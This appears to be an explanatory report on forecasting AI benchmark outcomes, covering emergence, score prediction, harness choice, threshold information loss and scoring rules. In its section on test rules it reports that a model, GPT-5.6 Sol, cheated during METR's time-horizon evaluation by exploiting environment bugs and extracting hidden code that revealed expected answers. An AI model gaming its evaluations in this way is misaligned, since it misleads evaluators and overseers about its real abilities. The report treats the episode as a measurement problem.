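Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small language models seem to lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They use the formula above to explain why. As models grow, the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, but an exact match requires every token to be right. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which the researchers admit is not true, but they found that it reproduced the shape of the published jumps.

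They tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted only exact answers, the ability to produce four- or five-digit results appeared abruptly in the largest models. When they rescored the same outputs by how many edits each would need to become correct, the improvement was gradual. By adding test questions, they also found that the smaller models got some answers exactly right, but too few for a short test to detect.

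Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported there. The researchers also created a jump on purpose in networks that compress and reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. A threshold in a forecasting question can likewise make steady progress in a benchmark score look like a sudden jump.

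The paper does not claim that language models never gain abilities suddenly, and Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists did not think it had ruled out emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in detail in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of many sizes on the same data and compared test scores with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token during its initial training. On eight of twelve datasets, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and mathematics word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

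For the exams, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, and they still found the turning point. This is evidence against scoring being the explanation for every jump. The evidence from the Brier score, which here averages the squared errors in a model's probabilities for the possible answers, is less clear because that score had already begun to improve before the turning point. However, Du and colleagues argue that the score can improve without the answers getting better.

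*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes that are hard to attribute to the scoring method. Several continuous measures of the models' output, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time. The models were small, though, and none of these measures is a benchmark score.

Both explanations can be right for different tasks. If scoring causes the jump, a finer measure will show progress well before the system passes, but if the ability itself arrives suddenly, there may be no earlier progress to measure. The published score determines whether the system passes, so a forecaster who dismisses a jump as an artefact will still be wrong if it puts the system over the threshold.

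### Predicting scores from training

Developers can measure partial progress that outsiders rarely see, which should help them predict a model's scores before training ends. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early success. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often the model would solve problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. OpenAI based these predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation.

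OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate. If a problem takes ten steps and each succeeds with probability p, the pass rate is p¹⁰, and its logarithm is ten times the logarithm of p. But the method needs smaller models that solve each problem at least occasionally, because the logarithm can't be estimated when the measured pass rate is zero. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The result is therefore of little use for predicting performance on problems that smaller models never solve, which often decide whether a later system reaches a high threshold.

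Since the GPT-4 forecast, developers have made large gains by training models further after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that the importance of this later training depends on the test. Models straight from pretraining scored close to the best results achieved with later training on tests of knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and on following instructions. A forecast based only on pretraining would miss most of that difference.

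Even without later training, the link between training and test scores can be weak. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines where the link breaks on multiple-choice tests. It starts with the log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between this log-probability and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Considering only the listed answers reduced that share to 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

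The wrong answer choices weaken the correlation. A larger model may give more probability to the correct choice but also to one particular wrong one, and it is marked right only if the correct choice gets more. Using the Brier score instead of right-or-wrong marks did not restore the correlation. This qualifies the 2023 argument, because a continuous measure can remove a jump without making the score easy to predict. However, these correlations are for single questions, and some of the irregularity should cancel out when scores are averaged over a whole benchmark.

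Many whole tasks are irregular too. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related test scores to pretraining loss. Only 18, or 39%, closely followed a simple trend. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or shot up suddenly. The researchers also compared ten tasks that two separate studies had used, and found different trends on three. On a test of common sense, for example, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in the other. The studies differed in details such as how many answers the models had to choose from.

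Lourie and colleagues apply a strict standard, counting a sudden S-shaped rise as unpredictable because it is hard to extrapolate. Forecasters, however, routinely fit S-curves to benchmark scores. Lourie and colleagues also say better methods may overcome the problem. Still, their results are a reason to check that a trend exists on a given task before relying on it.

More recent work suggests that pretraining loss could improve these predictions. According to a survey of the field in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), it corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's size and design change. This helps developers comparing their own models more than outsiders comparing models from rival companies.

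*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures partial progress by how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps once it sees the steps before them. When several such measures were combined to rank 18 models on unfamiliar reasoning tests, the ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text. During training, the measures also predicted accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods. This is a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's thousandfold one, and the method requires access to the model's token probabilities.

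*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual S-curve as too rigid and replaces it with a neural network. The network uses a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens to predict a distribution for the model's later accuracy, so a developer could calculate the probability of reaching any threshold.

### Luck near the threshold

Even a forecaster who knows a system's ability exactly can't be sure whether it will pass a benchmark with a limited number of tasks. Suppose a system would solve 68% of all tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains 200 of them. Its expected score is 136 correct answers, and a 70% threshold requires 140. That is only about 0.6 standard deviations higher, so the system will reach the threshold about 30% of the time.

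The probability changes quickly as the true rate moves past the threshold.

| True success rate | Chance of scoring at least 70% on 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| 64% | 4% |
| 68% | 30% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 72% | 76% |
| 76% | 98% |

More tasks make the result more reliable. With 2,000 tasks, the system with a true success rate of 68% would reach 70% only about 3% of the time. With 40 tasks, the number in Cybench, it would pass almost half the time.

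A lucky pass is more likely when a forecasting question is about the best reported score among several systems. If five systems each have a true rate of 68%, which is below the threshold, each has about a 30% chance of passing on the 200 tasks. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

In practice all five systems take the same test, so their results are not independent. If the 200 tasks happen to be slightly easier than usual, every system benefits, whereas luck in a system's own run affects only that system. The chance of at least one pass would stay at 30% if all five systems solved exactly the same tasks, and would be about 63% if half of the variance in each score came from the shared tasks and half from separate runs.

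Repeated runs affect only the luck that varies from run to run. A company that runs its model five times and publishes the best result raises its chance of passing, while one that publishes the average reduces the role of chance. Neither approach changes how easy the tasks happen to be. A forecaster who extends a trend in scores on the same benchmark has already accounted for most of the effect of task difficulty, because earlier systems faced the same tasks.

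### One model, several scores

The rules of a test can affect scores much more than luck does. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down anything it needs to remember. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows scores for four of the six reasoning effort levels that ARC Prize tested.

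| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra passes any threshold between 63% and 99% with one harness and fails it with the other. The harness also matters more than the reasoning effort, since Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

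Forecasters had some warning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing conversations had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with a position on an ARC-AGI-3 question could have asked then which harness would count.

Mixing the two results also exaggerates the pace of progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

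The Standard harness lets readers compare companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both. A third harness let Astra write and run its own code, which complicates comparison with the human baseline because the people who set it had no such tools.

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

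| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The question "Is Sol's horizon at least 24 hours?" would resolve No under the first rule and Yes under the others. Sol's rank also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while counting cheating as success raises the estimate more than tenfold.

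Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with an ability it has not shown, while counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have succeeded honestly. Discarding these attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Only five of the 228 tasks in the set take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

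### Flawed tasks and later corrections

Tests contain mistakes, and fixing them can change which systems pass. Suppose a benchmark has a pass threshold of 70% and 100 tasks, ten of which have wrong answer keys. A system that solves 66 tasks fails. If the organisers then remove the ten bad tasks, none of which the system could have got credit for, its score becomes 66 out of 90, or 73%, and it passes without having improved.

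Flaws in a benchmark matter most when the passing threshold is high. Analyses that Epoch AI cites suggest that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. If so, whether a system can reach 95% depends partly on whether the faulty tests reject correct solutions, which lowers scores, or accept incorrect ones, which raises them.

FrontierMath has had both kinds of problem. Epoch AI's correction of the benchmark in June 2026 raised scores, as the first section described. But a model can also get credit without doing the intended mathematics, because the benchmark checks only the final answer, which the model can sometimes guess from an informal argument. Scores also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI's own tests gave its o3 model about 24%, but the highest score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%, so o3 would pass a 20% threshold in OpenAI's tests and fail it in Epoch AI's. The 2025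 survey gave respondents OpenAI's figure as the starting point and then used Epoch AI's tests to settle the question.

OSWorld changes while people are using it. A major update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and its maintainers have since rewritten 10% of the instructions. Another 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the web. Two systems that received the same score a few months apart may therefore have taken noticeably different tests.

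After Epoch AI's correction, the best OSWorld result for 2025 beat the human score by only 0.2 points, which is less than one of the benchmark's 361 tasks. The standard error of a 72.6% score on 361 tasks is about 2.3 points, more than ten times the gap, so the corrected result is poor evidence that the system is better than the students who set the human score.

When a test is incomplete, as with the five-task RE-Bench result for 2025, the highest possible average score depends on which tasks the tester leaves out. Estimates of the best possible score range from 1.25 on one RE-Bench task to 2.53 on another. The estimated maximum average is 1.82 for all seven tasks, but ranges from 1.54 to 2.03 for sets of five. A score of 1.5 could therefore be close to perfect or well short of it, depending on the set.

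### What a question should settle in advance

Question writers can prevent many of these disputes by choosing the rules before anyone knows the result. "Will an AI score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" doesn't specify the set of tasks, the harness or the source of the score. A better version is "On 31 December 2026, will ARC Prize's leaderboard list a score of at least 90.0% on the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness?" This specifies all three, and the decimal place in "90.0%" prevents an argument about whether 89.6% rounds up.

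The criteria should also specify how many attempts a system gets, how much it may spend, and whether a partial test counts. The simplest way to handle cheating is to accept the tester's main published figure, if there is one. METR gave three figures for Sol and endorsed none, so the criteria would also need to specify whether METR's usual rule applies or the question has no answer.

The criteria need a cutoff date for corrections. A question writer might accept any revision within 30 days of the deadline and ignore later ones. A longer wait makes the answer more accurate but delays feedback to the forecasters. If the organisers replace the tasks, the criteria should say whether the original version still counts, and what happens if nobody runs it any more. Sometimes the subject of a question disappears. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI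 removed that category from its framework in April, and the question ended without an answer.

Anyone writing a forecasting question that relies on one source should consider whether that source will be free to publish. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the results. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Without a second source or a default answer, a question could stay open even though someone has measured the result.

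Stricter criteria can exclude results that some readers would care about more. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 question above could resolve No even though a system scores almost 100% with its developer's own tools. An author can ask the question once for each harness, and the difference between the two forecasts then shows how much forecasters expect the harness to affect the result.

An author can also require stronger evidence than a single score just above the threshold, such as a 95% confidence interval whose lower end reaches 70%. On 200 tasks, a system would then need to score about 76%. This makes a lucky pass by a weaker system much less likely, but systems whose true rate is close to 76% will still pass or fail partly by chance.

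When the criteria are unclear, a forecaster has to predict the ruling as well as the result. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of passing if the author counts only the Standard harness and a 90% chance if the author accepts any harness. If the forecaster thinks the strict reading is 70% likely, the probability of Yes is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90, or 34%. Another forecaster who agrees about the system but thinks the strict reading is 30% likely should answer 66%.

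## How much information is lost when a score is reduced to pass or fail?

At the end of 2025, the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, the figure Epoch AI used to grade that year's forecasting survey. This score passes an 80% threshold by 0.9 points and misses an 85% threshold by 4.1. Someone who saw only those two results would know that the score was between 80% and 85%, but not where in that range. If they saw only the result for the 80% threshold, they would know just that the score was at least 80%.

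A near miss can also make an accurate forecast look worse than an inaccurate one. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* asked for the score itself, and its latest estimate was 81.8%, only 0.9 points above the actual score of 80.9%. If the question had instead asked whether the score would reach 81%, a person who trusted this estimate would have been wrong, while a person who expected 60% would have been right. Such accidents tend to even out over many questions, but judging forecasters this way takes more questions than comparing their predicted scores with the actual ones.

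### A formula for the loss

Suppose results come from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ and an unknown mean μ. They could be scores from repeated runs of one system, or the gaps between forecast and actual scores on many benchmarks. An analyst who sees the values of n results can estimate μ by their average, which has variance σ²/n.

An analyst who sees only passes and fails has to work backwards from the pass rate. If the threshold is X, its distance from the mean in standard deviations is z = (X − μ)/σ. Each result fails with probability Φ(z), the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and passes with probability 1 − Φ(z). The observed pass rate over n results therefore has variance Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))/n.

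To convert this into an error in μ, the analyst needs to know how quickly the pass rate changes with the mean. If μ rises by one small unit, the pass rate rises by φ(z)/σ, where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. Dividing the variance of the pass rate by the square of this slope gives the variance of the estimate of μ:

σ²Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)) / (nφ(z)²)

Statisticians measure information as one divided by the variance of the best possible estimate in a large sample. The fraction of the information that pass-or-fail data keep is therefore σ²/n divided by the variance above:

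φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))]

Both n and σ cancel out, so the loss depends only on how far the threshold is from the mean.

| Threshold's distance above the mean (z) | Chance of passing | Information kept | Pass-or-fail results needed to match one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 58% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 16% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 27% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 69 |

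When the threshold is far from the mean score, nearly every result is the same, so each one adds little information. The loss is equally large whether nearly everything fails or nearly everything passes.

Suppose a forecaster's predictions are 5 points too low on average, and actual scores scatter around the corrected predictions (5 points higher) with a standard deviation of 10 points. From 16 scores, a reviewer can estimate this bias with a standard error of 2.5 points. To match that precision with pass-or-fail answers, the reviewer would need about 25 questions if the thresholds were at the corrected predictions, 37 if they were 10 points away, and 122 if they were 20 points away.

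Better statistical methods cannot remove this loss. Kipnis and Duchi (2017), in *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements*, prove that in large samples, estimating a normal mean from one yes-or-no fact about each result takes at least π/2, or about 1.57, times as many results as estimating it equally well from the exact scores. This holds even if each yes-or-no question depends on the earlier answers. The loss in the table's first row equals this minimum, so no yes-or-no question can do better than a threshold at the mean.

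Nobody knows the mean in advance, but *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (2019) shows that moving the threshold once is enough to reach the limit in large samples. An analyst estimates the mean from a first batch of passes and fails, then uses this estimate as the threshold for the remaining results. Suppose there are 1,000 results and the threshold starts one standard deviation from the mean. If the threshold stays there, the passes and fails give about as much information about the mean as 440 scores. If the analyst moves it after the first 100 results, they give about as much as 615 scores. People who write a new benchmark question every year can do something similar by setting each threshold near the score they expect, although AI scores rise so quickly that last year's estimate will usually be too low.

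The formula assumes that the analyst knows the spread of the scores. Otherwise, pass/fail results at a single threshold can leave the mean undetermined, no matter how many results there are. A pass rate of 16% at a threshold of 85% could come from a mean of 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points, or a mean of 80% with a standard deviation of 5.

### Counting bits

Information theory offers another way to measure what a result is worth, based on how much uncertainty it removes. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the chance of passing is p, the answer carries on average

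H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is never more than 1, and it is only about 0.29 when p is 5%. In that case a pass would be very informative, at 4.3 bits, but a fail carries only 0.07 bits and happens 95% of the time.

If a forecaster's distribution for the score is normal with a standard deviation of 8 points, learning the score to the nearest point provides about 5 bits of information. A pass-or-fail answer provides at most 1 bit, or about a fifth as much, while the formula above gives a figure of up to 64%. The two measures differ because most of the 5 bits describe the random scatter of a single result, which is of little use for estimating the mean. The formula is therefore the better measure for learning about a system's underlying level, while bits are better for someone who wants to know its exact score.

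### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Statisticians have long objected to researchers in other fields splitting measurements into two categories. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) calculates how splitting one of two normally distributed variables into high and low affects their correlation. A split at the mean reduces the share of variance that one variable explains in the other to 64% of its original value. A split one standard deviation from the mean reduces it to 44%, and a split at 1.5 standard deviations to 27%. These percentages match the table because both problems lead to the same formula. In one of Cohen's examples, a study needs 84 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but 133 people after a split at the mean.

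Splitting both variables loses more information than splitting one. A reviewer of forecasts does this by recording every probability above 50% as "predicted a pass" and every score as "passed" or "failed". Cohen estimated that splitting both at the mean is equivalent to discarding about 60% of the cases. Delaney and Maxwell later showed that published formulas for splitting both variables were incorrect, though not by much for small or moderate correlations. For two normal variables split at their means, the exact correlation after splitting is (2/π) arcsin(r), where r is the original correlation. For an original correlation of 0.30, this gives 0.194, compared with 0.191 by Cohen's method. For an original correlation of 0.90, it gives 0.71, compared with Cohen's 0.57. Delaney and Maxwell also found that splitting predictors can sometimes make effects look larger rather than smaller.

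Benchmark scores are noisy, and reducing them to pass or fail adds a new error to the one already there. For this reason, Cohen calls it a misconception that a crude measurement justifies a split. If a score of 80.9% comes from 500 tasks, its standard error is about 1.8 points. Readers need to see the score to allow for this uncertainty, because "passed 80%" doesn't show whether the result was close enough to the threshold for luck to matter.

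*Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) shows how much information can be lost by splitting a measurement into two categories, using data from 207 patients in a trial of a liver-disease drug. Levels of bilirubin, a substance in the blood that strongly predicts death from the disease, differed slightly between the treatment groups. When the researchers corrected for this using only "high" or "low" bilirubin, the drug appeared to cut the death rate by 24%, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.17). With the full measurements, the estimated reduction was 39% (p = 0.014). In a separate comparison, a model that used patients' exact age and bilirubin explained 31% more of the variation in survival than one that split both at the median.

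Royston and colleagues accept that doctors often need categories to make decisions. They recommend using the full measurements to calculate each patient's risk and dividing patients into groups only at the end. A derived forecast likewise applies a benchmark's threshold only at the end.

They also warn against choosing the cut after seeing the data. Trying every possible cut and keeping the most impressive one raises the false positive rate from 5% to between 25% and 50%. The chosen cut is also unstable. When they repeatedly split the liver patients into random halves, the best cut for age was usually around 52 in one half and 65 in the other. A reviewer of AI forecasts who sets the threshold after seeing a score of 80.9% can likewise make it a pass by choosing 80% or a fail by choosing 85%.

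A much larger data set suggests that researchers don't recruit enough extra participants to make up for the lost information. Erik van Zwet, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell studied 21,435 medical trials, which van Zwet describes in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026). Two thirds of the trials had a binary outcome. These had more participants on average than trials with a numerical outcome, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of converting a numerical outcome to a binary one, because some outcomes, such as death, are binary by nature, and the two groups of trials may differ in other ways.

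### When a threshold loses little

If a decision depends only on whether a system passes, the score adds nothing to that decision once the result is known. Suppose a company requires the same safeguards for every system that reaches 70% on some test. Systems scoring 71% and 95% would then need the same safeguards, but the company would still want the scores to judge how soon its next system might pass. One reader of van Zwet's post makes the point with the example of an athletics coach, who must decide whether to pick a runner for the Olympics but has no reason to use a stopwatch that reads only "fast" or "slow".

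The scale of a score may also have no stable meaning. Going from 40% to 50% on a benchmark may require much more or much less progress than going from 80% to 90%, so averaging such gains can mislead. This is a reason to ignore the distances between scores, but not necessarily their order. Van Zwet notes that, for normally distributed data, a standard test that uses only the order of the values is 95% as efficient as one that uses the values themselves. A pass-or-fail split is at most 64% as efficient.

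The case for a threshold is stronger when people disagree about the number but agree on which side of the threshold it falls. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed widely because of cheating, but all three were above 8 hours. A question with an 8-hour threshold would avoid the dispute, although the uncertainty range of the lowest estimate extends below 8 hours.

Reducing scores to pass or fail loses little information when they are at a benchmark's floor or ceiling. If every system scores zero, a list of scores is no more informative than a list of fails. Little is also lost if half the systems score close to zero and the rest close to 100%, because any threshold in between separates the two groups. For medical data with many zeros, van Zwet suggests that it can make sense to analyze separately how many patients have any symptoms and how many symptoms those patients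 have. A forecaster could likewise ask whether any system will solve at least one problem on a very hard benchmark, and separately how many it will solve if it does.

The loss also depends on the shape of the distribution. The 64% figure is for a normal distribution. Royston and colleagues report that a split at the median of an exponential distribution, which has one long tail, keeps only 48%. A threshold at the centre of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and two heavy tails, keeps all the information about the centre in large samples, because extreme values in that distribution reveal little about the centre beyond which side of it they are on.

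A threshold can even detect an effect better than a finer scale if all the change happens at one point. In simulated medical trials, *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025) found a scenario in which splitting an ordered set of outcomes at its first step gave a better chance of detecting the treatment's effect than methods that used the whole order. In other scenarios, a different split worked best. To choose the right split, a researcher would have had to know in advance where the effect would appear, which the simulations gave no way to predict.

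### Using several thresholds

Question writers can recover much of the loss by asking about more than one threshold on the same benchmark. Cox (1957) studied where to divide a normal distribution into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible. The formula for a single threshold extends to several thresholds. Each group contributes the squared difference between the heights of the normal curve at its two edges, divided by the probability of landing in the group. The sum of these contributions is the fraction of information kept. With the best placement, two thresholds keep 81%, three keep 88% and four keep 92%.

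Using several thresholds also helps when scores turn out higher or lower than expected. The table compares one threshold with three spaced one standard deviation apart.

| Distance of the mean from the middle threshold | One threshold | Three thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 88% |
| 1 standard deviation | 44% | 78% |
| 2 standard deviations | 13% | 46% |

Three thresholds that miss by a full standard deviation therefore keep more information than a single threshold placed perfectly.

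A market on SWE-bench Verified shows why placement still matters. The creator of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* divided the possible scores at 60%, 70%, 75%, 85% and 90%. At one point, traders gave these probabilities:

| Best score at the end of 2025 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 53% to 60% | 0.9% |
| 60% to 70% | 0.9% |
| 70% to 75% | 3% |
| 75% to 85% | 59% |
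| 85% to 90% | 31% |
| 90% to 100% | 5% |

By these probabilities, a question about 90% alone would have provided 0.29 bits on average, and one about 85% alone would have provided 0.94. All five thresholds together provide about 1.5 bits. The thresholds at 60% and 70% add very little because almost nobody expected such low scores. A threshold at 80% would have been more useful, adding another 0.59 bits if it had divided the most likely range into two equally likely parts.

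The answers for different thresholds on one benchmark are not independent. A score of 80.9% settles all five thresholds in the Manifold market at once, and a score above 90% would have changed both Nos to Yeses. A reviewer with 20 benchmarks and five thresholds for each has 100 answers but only 20 scores, so treating the answers as 100 separate tests would greatly overstate the evidence. If the scores on three benchmarks were independent and equally informative about a forecaster's bias, one well-placed threshold on each would provide about twice as much information as three thresholds on one of them. Extra thresholds are still worth having, because adding them only requires asking a few more questions, while adding a benchmark requires building it and running the tests.

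## How are these forecasts scored?

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A forecaster can score well under one rule and poorly under another on the same benchmark, so any claim that one forecaster is more accurate than another depends partly on the rule.

### Scoring a probability of passing

The usual scoring rule for binary questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). A forecaster who gives a system a 31% chance of passing scores 0.31² ≈ 0.10 if it fails and 0.69² ≈ 0.48 if it passes. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

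Published figures don't all use this scale. Aldous, a statistician at Berkeley, notes that forecasting tournaments double the squared error, so 0.25 becomes 0.50. Authors also disagree about whether a higher score should be better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), although most recent work treats lower as better.

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The 31% forecast of a pass scores −ln 0.69 = 0.37 after a fail and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 after a pass.

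The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. Suppose a system passes after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, which are almost equal because the Brier score cannot exceed 1. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who said 0% would get an infinite penalty. The choice of rule therefore matters most for questions about unlikely breakthroughs.

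### Why honest probabilities do best

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of passing is p but states q. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. Forecasters therefore expect their best score when they state exactly what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The other term, p(1 − p), is the penalty from the uncertainty itself. With p = 0.31, even an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.21.

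The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but some rules that look reasonable are not. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, forecasters would have a reason to report 0% or 100% instead of what they believed. A forecaster who believed the probability was 31% would expect a penalty of 0.43 for reporting 31% and only 0.31 for reporting 0%.

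Calibration alone doesn't guarantee a good Brier score. If 30% of the questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who always answers 30% is calibrated and scores 0.21. Another forecaster can split the same questions into two halves, one where 10% resolve Yes and one where 50% do. This forecaster answers 10% for the first half and 50% for the second, and is also calibrated but scores a better 0.17. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call this quality sharpness in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, and describe the goal of forecasting as maximizing sharpness while staying calibrated.

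### Skill relative to a baseline

An average Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would average 0.25 on questions with even odds, but 0.09 on questions with a 10% chance of Yes. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery consider scores directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same questions.

When forecasters have answered different questions, reviewers often compare each of them with a baseline instead. For a rule whose best possible score is zero, the skill score is

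skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and anyone who does worse than the baseline has a negative skill.

A forecaster's skill score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose 20% of questions about benchmark thresholds resolve Yes. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, while answering 20% every time scores 0.16. A forecaster who averages 0.18 has a skill score of 28% against someone who always says 50%, but −12.5% against someone who always says 20%, the base rate. For AI benchmarks, an extended trend line is harder to beat than either of these baselines, and anyone with a list of past scores can produce one.

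Skill scores can also reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper, even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. On a single question with a baseline of 20%, the baseline scores 0.64 after a pass and 0.04 after a fail. Dividing a forecaster's score by the baseline's therefore makes an error after a fail count 16 times as much as an equal error after a pass. A forecaster who believed the chance of a pass was 31% would get the best expected skill score by stating about 3%. Averaging scores over many independent questions before dividing removes almost all the benefit of this hedging.

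Scores also depend on when people forecast. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over time, so a prediction that stands for two weeks counts twice as much as one that stands for a week. Someone who joins a question a few days before the deadline, when the result is nearly known, is likely to score better than someone who answered a year earlier, so a fair comparison uses only the period when both had a forecast.

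### Scoring a predicted distribution

A predictive distribution gives a probability of passing for every possible threshold. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores for all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the score will be at most x, and y is the actual score. The term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise.

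The forecast from the second section was a normal distribution with a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 8. As an example, the table gives its Brier scores at five thresholds if the actual score is 69 or 71.

| Threshold | Forecast chance of passing | Brier score if the result is 69 | Brier score if the result is 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.7% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 77% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
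| 70 | 31% | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 80 | 4% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 90 | 0.1% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Only the row for 70 changes. If the forecast covered only that threshold, the forecaster's penalty would rise almost fivefold because the system scored two points higher.

CRPS changes much less. For a normal forecast, Gneiting gives a formula that replaces the integral. With z = (y − μ)/σ, the distance of the result from the forecast mean in standard deviations, it can be written as

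CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

A result of 69 gives a CRPS of 2.3 points, and a result of 71 gives 3.1. The difference is small because the higher result changes the answers only for thresholds between 69 and 71. The Brier score at each of those thresholds rises by about 0.38, which adds about 0.8 over the two-point range.

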